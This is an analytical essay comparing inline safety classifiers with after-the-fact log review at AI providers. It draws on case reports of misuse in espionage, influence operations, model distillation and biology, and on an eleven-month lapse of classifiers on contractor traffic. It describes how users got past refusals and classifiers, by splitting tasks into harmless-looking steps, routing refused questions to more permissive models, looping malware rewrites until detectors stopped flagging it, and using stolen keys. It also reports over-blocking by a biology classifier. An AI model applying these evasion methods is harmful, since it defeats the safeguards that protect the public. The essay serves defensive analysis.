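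The 18 days included negotiations with the government, so the engineering took less time than that. The service was closed to all customers during this period. No provider would do that routinely, but it is the only response certain to stop an unfixed jailbreak. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique exposed none of the capabilities that made Fable 5 dangerous. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

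Anthropic has put more effort into finding jailbreaks before attackers do. It raised its top bounty from $26,000 to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month took part in the bounty program between May 2025 and February 2026. By October 2026, Anthropic had also built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounty program, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. These tests can show that a jailbreak is possible, but not whether a customer has used one.

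### Did the change last?

Anthropic's documents from later in 2026 suggest that log review kept a minor role against biological and chemical weapons but a larger one elsewhere. The June system card lists inline classifiers, control over exemptions, bounties, threat intelligence, rapid fixes and security for the model as protections against known types of these weapons, but doesn't list offline monitoring.

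For cyberattacks, by contrast, Anthropic lists offline monitoring as one of the layers it adds to the classifiers in Fable 5's safeguards. Its June announcement also mentions defenses that analyze patterns of misuse after the fact. The company has also kept investigating past misuse in general, and its September report (Anthropic, 2026) presents cases from December 2025 through August 2026.

The difference makes some sense because cyberattacks are common enough for reviewers to find real ones, and an attacker often has to use the model for many steps against a real target. A security company or a victim may also notice the attack and supply a date, a network address or a piece of code to search for. A biological weapons project, though, may leave no outside trace until it is too late to stop it.

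It is less clear whether Anthropic's position had changed by the August 2026 risk report. thezvi writes that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports, but that doesn't establish that the position is the same. The same summary mentions that a few contractors found a way to get unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Anthropic reviewed the logs afterwards and judged the risk to be low. So even if the company no longer routinely searches its logs for weapons misuse, it still uses them to investigate other incidents.

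### Traffic outside the classifiers

Anthropic exempts some customers from its inline classifiers because legitimate work can require blocked content. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need to ask the same questions that a weapons classifier is built to stop, and further training can't enable the classifier to identify who is asking. Before granting an exemption, Anthropic manually checks whether the organization is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its systems secure.

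In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other people also had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to let any authorized user of Claude Gov, its product for US government networks that handle secret information, use it without the classifiers. Millions of people hold the necessary security clearances, though far fewer would use the product.

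Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees at large organizations from its classifier if they can show that they need it. Before then, it exempted the whole organization. The change reduces the number of people whose stolen password or API key would give an attacker unfiltered access. The company pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on sale, especially from exempt organizations, and says it monitors how trusted customers use the model. For these customers, prior vetting and usage monitoring replace the classifier.

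Weaker models are outside the system as well. Anthropic judged in February that Claude Haiku 4.5 and several older models gave too little help with weapons to need the stronger safeguards, so it relied on refusal training, usage rules and user reports for those models. Classifiers can also be switched off by mistake, as they were for 133 million contractor exchanges, according to The Next Web.

Cybersecurity needs exemptions even more than biology does, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

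- prohibited uses, such as ransomware and stealing data, which Fable 5 should always block;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or testing a company's defenses by breaking in, which it also blocks for now;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, of which it blocks a large fraction;
- benign use, such as debugging and installing security updates, which it should allow.

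A legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and with whose permission, and neither is visible in the request. Anthropic says it will block the high-risk group until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Until then, it directs security professionals to Claude Opus 4.8 and a verification program.

These classifiers are also designed to cover phishing that delivers malware, but not fraud and scams without malware. An email that imitates a bank and asks for a password would be left to a separate classifier, if one exists, or to the model's refusal training and later review. A provider that says it has strong inline blocking for cyber misuse may therefore still depend on log review for much of what the public would call cybercrime.

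### How Fable 5 hands requests to another model

When one of Fable 5's new classifiers flags a request, what happens next depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, the newest Claude Opus model answers instead and the user gets a notice. The API blocks the request by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have a substitute model answer. Some other Claude products switch models and don't let the user turn this off.

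Because a flagged user can still get an answer, Anthropic can set the classifiers to flag far more. The company wrote in the system card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Its June announcement describes a wider safety margin than in any earlier release.

The protection is limited to the difference in capability between the two models. Flagged cyber requests get roughly the help that Opus 4.8 would give, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 adds nothing to an attacker's abilities beyond that. But Opus 4.8 is itself capable. With its normal cyber safeguards in place, an automated attacker got it to complete 57 percent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 5 percent for Fable 5, though some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. By August, flagged biology questions went to the newer Opus 5, so the help available after a flag grows as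 Anthropic updates its second-best model.

The switch can also come late in a long task, so inline blocking has a short exposure window of its own on agent tasks. In Anthropic's test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, so the classifiers stopped most of them early. Still, the user kept the work from those first 27 turns, and a weaker model could continue it.

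At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a safeguard against helping other companies build frontier language models, and users could not see it working. Fortune (2026) reported a sharp reaction from AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic told the magazine, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and changed the safeguard so that it openly switches to an Opus model. The company also warned that users might see more false positives as it adjusted the classifiers to new threats.

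One advantage of a hidden response, which log review shares, is that it gives an attacker no cue to try another wording. But a legitimate user gets no warning either and may rely on the weakened answer, a risk that log review avoids.

### Loosening the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It expected this to frustrate people with ordinary questions about lab results or homework, but considered it better than delaying the model for weeks or months. On August 7, 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests.

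The engineers rewrote the list of permitted and blocked content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Most health and educational questions now go through. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic has since opened a verification program that gives life scientists access to other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

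If the new classifier stops everything dangerous that the old one stopped, at least 85 percent of the old switches were unnecessary. This shows how much a provider may inconvenience legitimate users when it is unsure which requests are dangerous. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so readers can't tell how much protection the company gave up.

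The figure is also not a false positive rate, because it only compares the new classifier with the old one. If the old classifier switched 2 percent of all conversations, the new one would switch 0.3 percent, and if the old one switched 10 percent, the new one would switch 1.5 percent. Both new rates would be far above the 0.05 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a weapons classifier, which is unsurprising because Fable 5's classifier covers a much wider area of biology.

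### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI described a different two-stage check for biology in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a browser and other software for the user. A fast classifier first detects whether the text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assesses whether it is dangerous.

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade checks whether an exchange looks harmful, while the first stage of OpenAI's checks its topic. Topic is easier to judge than harm, and checking it first leaves the difficult decision to the stronger reasoning model in the second stage. But that model then has to process every exchange about biology, including the harmless ones. An attacker can also try to disguise the topic so that the request never reaches the second stage.

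The system blocks a harmful request only if both stages flag it, so a miss at either stage lets the request through. If the topic classifier recognizes 95 percent of harmful biology requests and the reasoning model catches 90 percent of those it receives, the whole system catches 85.5 percent. Anyone comparing companies' published figures needs to know whether they cover one stage or the complete system, and whether the test requests were plain or disguised.

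OpenAI also takes action against accounts, so the monitor is only part of the arrangement.

A topic filter would do little to separate cyber misuse from legitimate work, since an attacker's requests can look like ordinary programming. OpenAI's rerouting of high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic and its notices about multiple flags suggest that the company relies more on a user's history when a single request is ambiguous. OpenAI also applies extra blocking to customers with zero data retention, which is the clearest example in the companies' documents of inline blocking replacing log review where review isn't possible.

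### Cloud platforms that filter after the text appears

Many businesses use these models through a cloud company instead of the developer. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on Azure, and Amazon offers models from several companies on Bedrock. Both services let a business choose asynchronous filtering, which shows the text before the filter has checked it.

Showing text to the reader before the filter has checked it avoids most of the delay a filter would cause, but lets some harmful text through. If a model writes 60 tokens a second and the filter runs two seconds behind, the reader has about 120 tokens by the time the filter stops the answer, which is roughly 90 words and longer than many scam emails.

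How much harm a delayed filter lets through depends on the content. An insult that disappears after two seconds does little harm, and a long set of laboratory instructions loses most of its value if it stops after the first paragraph. A home address or stolen password takes only a few words, so a delayed filter gives almost no protection. An agent that acts on each piece of text as it arrives is worse still, because it may run a harmful command before the filter finishes.

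The choice also moves a safety decision from the AI company to its customer, who is affected more directly by the delay than by the risk. The model's developer can check some of this from outside. Anthropic, for example, regularly sends identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that its weapons classifiers block the same content on all three.

### Who checks what, and when

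| Provider and check | What it examines | When | Power to stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons classifiers | Requests and answers on its stronger models | During the exchange | Blocks the answer |
| Anthropic, Fable 5's added classifiers | Cyber, biology and chemistry, copying of the model, frontier AI development | During the exchange | Blocks, or passes the request to an Opus model |
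| Anthropic, offline monitoring | Past traffic; de-emphasized for weapons in 2026, still listed for Fable 5's cyber safeguards | After the answer | None over that answer; can lead to a better classifier |
| Anthropic, checks on exempt customers | The organization, its security and its use of the model | Before access and during use | Can refuse an exemption |
| OpenAI, biology monitor | Topic first, then danger | During the exchange | Can stop the answer |
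| OpenAI, cyber routing | High-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex | During the exchange | Passes the request to a less capable model |
| OpenAI, account enforcement | A user's record of flags | After one or more flags | Can end the user's access |
| Microsoft and Amazon, delayed filters | The answer as it streams | Shortly after the text appears | Stops only the rest of the answer |
| Microsoft, abuse monitoring | Flagged content and patterns in a customer's use | After the answer | None over that answer |

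## Case reports of misuse found by investigators

Providers describe how log review is supposed to work, but not how quickly it finds misuse. Published accounts of particular operations are better evidence of its speed, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators learn of suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing, ban the accounts and use their findings to improve the company's safeguards.

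None of the cases below includes all the dates needed to calculate an exposure window, but many include one date or a duration, which is often enough to set a minimum or maximum length for the window.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described cybercriminals who used AI coding agents to extort money over stolen data, a practice it labeled "vibe hacking". Anthropic's later *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates these findings to June, about two months before the public learned of them. The June date doesn't show when the extortion began. A ban is less effective against extortion than against many other crimes, because the criminal already has the data and can demand payment without the model.

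Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic's investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them, so the enforcement delay was shorter than ten days for some accounts. The detection delay is unknown because Anthropic does not say when the campaign began.

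This was a real-world decomposition attack. The group's software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and the operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. Anthropic writes that this kept the group unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign, and that the sustained attack eventually triggered detection.

A classifier that scored each exchange separately would have had little evidence of misuse. But the account activity included thousands of requests at peak times and several operations a second, far faster than anyone can type. An inline check that counted an account's recent requests could have detected this during the attack. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether a live system or a later search of the logs detected the activity.

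In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the model took between one and four hours to get from a first survey of a target to a foothold inside it, and a person spent at most ten minutes approving the work. Even at four hours each, sixty such sequences could run one after another in ten days. Evidence also suggests that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks, which is one reason Anthropic's warnings to affected organizations mattered as much as the bans.

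### What raised the alarm in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

Nine of the cases are influence operations, which spread political messages while hiding who is behind them. Two of these cases began with outside tips and two with internal detection systems. Anthropic attributes the other five to its own investigations, which could include cases that an automated system flagged first.

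A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, led Anthropic to an account that produced daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Another tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own service. It led Anthropic to a user in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. In both cases, Anthropic presumably already had the relevant conversations on file but needed somebody else to point to them.

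Evidence from outside the logs also helped in the case of a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of each other. A reviewer who read only one conversation would have learned little, because rewriting a news story is an ordinary request. Investigators connected the sites to a single customer through their shared publishing time and web hosting.

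In one biology case, a classifier blocked a request in May 2026, which prompted investigators to look into the user even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. If the model had answered, log review would probably have taken longer to identify the user.

### How long the operations ran

The table lists the most informative timings from the two espionage and misuse reports. Some durations cover an entire campaign, and others only the period that investigators examined.

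| Operation | Timing on record | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, 2025 | Ten-day investigation, start unknown | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | One month in spring 2026 | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Further attacks on other organizations |
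| Fake news sites | Active by September 2025, disrupted in December or later | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages |
| Russian drone-swarm developers | Started in mid-May 2026, disrupted by the end of August | Software tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Deceptive dating apps | Two weeks examined in April 2026 | AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people |
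| Avian influenza researcher | Several weeks | Thousands of messages, plans still at an early stage |

The news sites were active for at least eleven weeks before the ban. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on September 11, but it isn't clear whether its staff noticed the articles that day or later. Most of those eleven weeks were enforcement delay if they noticed the articles that day, and detection delay if they found them later.

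A former editor at a Russian state news outlet used Claude to produce political news and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's cases start with disruptions in December, so it acted at least nine weeks after the vote.

Other operations did much of their harm within a day or two. ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, they collected access credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. The earlier calculations assumed an illustrative ten-day exposure window, which is too long for these attacks but shorter than the window in several of the slower cases.

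One Russian-linked espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognized its malware and, if so, to rewrite and retest it until nothing flagged it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic doesn't state how long the agents did this or when it first noticed the group. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that Microsoft had described part of the same operation in July and August.

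### What inline blocking could have stopped

The malware loop was a good target for inline blocking because it relied on the model in every round. A refusal would have interrupted the loop immediately, whereas under log review it could continue until someone closed the accounts. The group might have switched to another model, but would have had to rebuild part of its system first. A classifier would still have had to recognize the rewriting as malicious, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got those requests past Claude's existing safeguards.

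Anthropic offers some indirect evidence that its newer inline checks work. It found malicious cyber activity on other Claude models but none on Fable 5 or its restricted counterparts. But customers could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered, because Anthropic released it in June and then suspended it for most of that month. Attackers also had good reason to choose a model with weaker safeguards, so the absence of cases doesn't show how many attacks the classifiers would stop if no alternative existed.

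Splitting up tasks helped users get around Claude's refusals in practice, much as it had in experiments. An Iranian user with free accounts at 16 nominal organizations was building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen hid the purpose of its missile guidance software in the same way. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group still got far enough to test-fire a rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

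In some operations, even a full conversation contained almost nothing for a content classifier to detect. The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. Their instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, no exchange showed the deception or the scheme for charging users. A Russian purchasing manager asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents, which are routine office work. The requests showed an attempt to get around European trade controls only when read together.

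The hacktivist ran the whole month's campaign on stolen API keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. An account-level review would find attacks on political parties among a legitimate company's normal requests, and banning the account would cut off the victim of the theft. A classifier that judges only the content isn't affected by who owns the key. This is a practical example of the simple model's result that extra accounts increase the harm under log review but not under inline blocking.

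Log review can come too late, even if it finds the user, when the misuse produces a tool that runs without the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local computers with a different AI model, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not affect the platform. Blocking the software requests would have slowed the project, although many of them probably resembled normal database and telecommunications work.

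### Biological research with an uncertain purpose

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served harmful purposes. The company describes five cases in detail but does not say whether they came from that search. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

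In May, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Under the proposal, a military research institute would have made the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Similar work can contribute to vaccines. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero data retention service to hide what its users asked.

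Anthropic writes that the request would normally have gone through this platform, so the discovery may have depended on one request taking an unusual route. The platform's developers also used Claude outside the zero data retention service, through gray-market resellers and fake accounts, and discussed their customers and the safety classifiers there. Investigators would have had access to those conversations, though not to the scientists'.

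Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network and warned other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. In the earlier formula, k (the number of accounts an attacker can go through) was at least two, and replacing an account took little time.

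The operator then changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. An automated test checked that questions Claude would normally refuse no longer reached it. The rerouting undermined log review as well as blocking, because a refusal had started the first investigation and the new design was meant to prevent refusals. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

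In the avian influenza case, inline blocking limited the harm without ending the project. A researcher planned experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. The weaker models gave the researcher a way around the classifiers, but a month of undetected use was much less dangerous than it would have been with a frontier model.

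The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone keep a virus at full strength or make it stronger. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. Such work can lead to painkillers as well as poisons, and the classifier was not designed to cover it. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, so it didn't have to decide whether the research itself was acceptable.

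Investigators could read the conversations at length and still could not determine the purpose, so more context would not have settled these cases. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, and that it needs stored data to notice misuse among them. It doesn't report how many of the 35 research efforts had triggered an inline block, so it is unclear how much the 30-day search added.

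### Distillation across thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from secretly copying Claude this way and accuses seven Chinese companies of doing so. The largest campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. That averages about 1.6 million a day, so each extra week before enforcement would have added about 11 million more.

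A competitor gains almost nothing from one answer to a programming question but can train a model on millions, so the harm builds up over the course of a campaign. Log reviewers therefore have many chances to find such a campaign before it has done most of its damage, provided that they can connect the accounts. Judging by the published figures, this was much easier for some campaigns than for others.

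| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | One day | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | Ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | Twenty days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account sending 850 requests a day would stand out from those of most chatbot users, though perhaps not from a busy software company's. Six requests a day is normal use. The Moonshot requests were also real questions from Moonshot's customers, which the company passed to Claude without telling them, so neither the number nor the subject of the requests would have looked odd.

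Anthropic looks for technical signs that accounts belong to the same reseller network and tries to trace the network to an organization before acting. Banning accounts in bulk had a limited effect on Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed one of nearly 5,000.

Real-time blocking can help here because distillers often want Claude's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to obtain this reasoning, and a classifier can learn to recognize such instructions. Anthropic now has classifiers for such attempts and blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a campaign. Zhipu's staff stopped trying to copy Fable 5's cyber skills after its safeguards degraded the results. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered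 weaker.

These accusations deserve more caution than the rest because Anthropic is accusing its competitors and took the figures from its own logs. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that in the same week, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation. The agencies' accusations support the general claim but not the count of 151 million.

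### From an investigation to a new classifier

The narrowest safeguard investigators can build from a case is a detection rule for one group, based on its habits, such as reused templates or a shared internet connection. Anthropic made rules like this after most of the influence operations, mainly to recognize the same people if they returned. These rules may not detect a different group with the same aim.

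A classifier for a type of content covers more users. The conventional weapons cases contributed to Anthropic's safeguards, and the company recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. After the 2025 espionage campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and started building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early. To hinder distillation, it also changed Claude to show a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied conversations less useful for training.

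Anthropic also studies banned accounts as a group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized each account's behavior, matched it to a standard catalog of attack methods and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Because the ratings are added, a case can still score high enough to be noticed when one part is missing, for example when a user has written working malware but investigators can't find a victim.

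The number of methods an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16. The 2025 espionage group used 30, about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score because its software chained the steps together with little human involvement. A reviewer who ranked accounts by the variety of suspicious requests could have put this group well down the list. Guru and colleagues learned more from what the accounts did with the model. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a network after breaking in scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

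Anthropic used these results to update its classifiers and extend its probes to behavior associated with high scores. Log review thus supplies examples and priorities for inline blocking, including for attacks nobody had thought to put in a test set.

It is hard to tell how much the new safeguards improve protection, because Anthropic gives no miss rates from before and after they were introduced, and none of the case reports includes the time from finding an operation to releasing a classifier based on it. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are doing more dangerous things with the model, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

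### Cases that never reach a report

These reports cover only the misuse that investigators found, and investigators are more likely to find long operations than short ones. Suppose log review has a 2 percent chance of detecting an operation on any given day. It would catch about 70 percent of operations that last 60 days but only 6 percent of those that last three. The reports would then contain mostly long operations, even if short ones were far more common.

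The end of the reporting period, by contrast, makes the exposure windows of recent cases look shorter than they really are. An operation that began in May 2026 could appear in the September report only if Anthropic disrupted it by the end of August. Operations that took longer to discover will appear in a later report or not at all.

The 832 accounts are also only a selection of those Anthropic banned that year. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic had enough detail to classify their methods. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts and human investigators found others, but the study doesn't report how many each found. The risk scores also rely partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so an attack that those classifiers can't recognize is less likely to enter the study and may receive too low a score if it does.

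Alexander Martin points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't disclose the overall scale of the misuse it detects, so readers can't tell what share of the serious cases it has published. Martin adds that OpenAI's comparable reporting lacks Anthropic's in-depth analysis of campaigns, so most of the detailed evidence comes from one company's account of its own work. Outsiders can check parts of that account, since Microsoft's findings match some of the Russian operation and journalists had described one of the surveillance vendors in 2023. But nobody outside Anthropic can check when it first noticed a user or how many earlier warnings it missed.

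Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, but publishing cases in which its model helped spies and criminals also exposes it to criticism. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it. If they stopped, outsiders would lose most of their evidence about log review, though researchers could still test real-time classifiers by attacking them.

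## Eleven months without filters: a natural experiment

The case reports describe users whom a safeguard or an investigator eventually noticed. For eleven months, neither defense covered a large group of Anthropic's users, but Anthropic could later check what they had typed. This gap in coverage resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets a treatment.

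The users were contractors who talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers to provide training feedback. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,660 each on average.

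Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer.

### One setting disabled both defenses

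The cause was a flag, a setting attached to requests, that Anthropic intended only for internal use. The flag turned off the blocking and, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, also stopped the system from recording the classifiers' alerts, so none reached a reviewer. The conversations stayed in storage, presumably because Anthropic needed them for training.

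Providers run two defenses partly so that one can cover for the other, and controlling both with one setting removes that benefit. If each defense is down 1 percent of the time and they fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If they always go down together because they share a setting, that rises to more than three and a half days a year.

Neither the classifier nor the reviewer had anything to judge here, unlike in the correlated misses discussed earlier, where two checks misjudge the same text. A better classifier or a more careful reviewer would therefore not have helped. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to de-emphasize offline monitoring probably made no difference either, since the flag stopped alerts from reaching any review mechanism.

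Two checks could have exposed the problem early. Anthropic already used test prompts to check its weapons classifiers on outside cloud platforms, and one sent from a contractor's account would have gone through unblocked on the first day. The company could also have counted alerts. Its latest classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a platform with 400,000 exchanges a day should produce about 200 alerts a day, but this one recorded none.

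### Searching the old transcripts

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, check every message people sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The table shows where they came from and how many of them Anthropic's staff reportedly read.

| Origin | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
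| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

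A provider that only blocked messages and stored nothing could not have checked what went through during the eleven months its filter was off. The search may not have been expensive. If the average message had 200 tokens, 133 million messages would come to about 27 billion tokens. Reading them at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens would cost about $80,000, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

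But the search came too late to stop anyone. A contractor who got a dangerous answer in June 2025 could have used it for ten months before the classifiers came on, and Anthropic could only have investigated the contractor afterwards.

Anthropic could also use the stored transcripts to compare inline blocking directly with log review, which the published experiments do not do. It could run its ordinary classifiers over these 133 million exchanges and compare the results with Sonnet 5's. This would show how many of the 1,197 transcripts the classifiers would have blocked, and whether they would have blocked anything the search missed. Neither The Next Web nor Clubic mentions such a comparison.

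### What the search may have missed

The reassuring result depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate, which neither account gives. Anthropic may have the data to estimate it, because red-teamers asked for dangerous biological content during those months and the company could presumably list their attempts from the assignments it gave them. Finding 378 would be an excellent result if they had made 400 serious attempts, but if they had made 4,000, the search would have missed more than nine in ten.

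Sonnet 5 flagged surprisingly few transcripts. At the 0.05 percent rate, the live classifiers would have flagged about 66,500 of the exchanges, more than 50 times the number of transcripts that the search marked as high risk. Part of the difference could come from accuracy, because recent general models raise fewer false alarms than many small classifiers. One transcript can also contain several flagged exchanges. But Anthropic may have set a high bar to keep the number of cases manageable for its staff, and a high bar misses more real misuse.

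The search also covered what people typed and apparently not what the models answered, so it could have missed attacks that show only when the two are read together. But most contractors had little reason to disguise their requests from a filter that wasn't running, though they still had to get past the model's refusal training. Their requests were probably plainer than those of attackers on the public service, and so easier to find.

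Most conversations were short, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The average contractor had thousands of exchanges, so someone could have spread a long project over many brief sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to piece together each person's conversations, and the published accounts describe only a search for harmful transcripts.

The red-teaming transcripts leave the largest doubt. By Anthropic's own reasoning, an attacker could have hidden well in a red-teaming job, because the work involved asking for dangerous information. Yet staff apparently read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If five had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about a two in three chance of missing all five. If 20 had, the chance of missing all of them would still have been about 18 percent. Reading the other 348 at five minutes each would take 29 hours.

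Even a complete reading of the transcripts might not reveal misuse, because a red-teamer who copies the answers for later use can produce the same transcript as one who just does the job. Anthropic would need other evidence, such as questions that went well beyond the assignment.

### What 50,000 people can show about everyone else

People who want biological weapons are so rare that a group of tens of thousands may contain none. The classifiers could therefore still matter, even though nothing bad seems to have happened among the contractors who went without them. Suppose the search would have caught any contractor who seriously misused the models. If one person in 17,000 did so over such a period, there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding nobody among 50,000. At the same rate, a service with ten million users would have about 600 such people. If the search would have caught only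 half of the contractors who misused the models, that number could be twice as high.

Contractors also differ from the public in that they have assigned tasks and an employer that presumably knows their names and pays them. They probably did not know that the classifiers were off, so the gap didn't attract attackers the way a public jailbreak might. If people with bad intentions had learned of it, they would have had a reason to apply for a job.

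More narrowly, the evidence suggests that ordinary contractors, left without this filter for months, did not ask for much that looked dangerous. Anthropic can reasonably treat harm from this gap as unlikely, but it has less reason to assume the same of the next one.

### The rating that Anthropic corrected

In its February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' help with chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering that misuse could happen on the feedback platforms. In August the company changed that rating to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade and specifies that it concerns non-novel weapons, meaning types people already know how to make.

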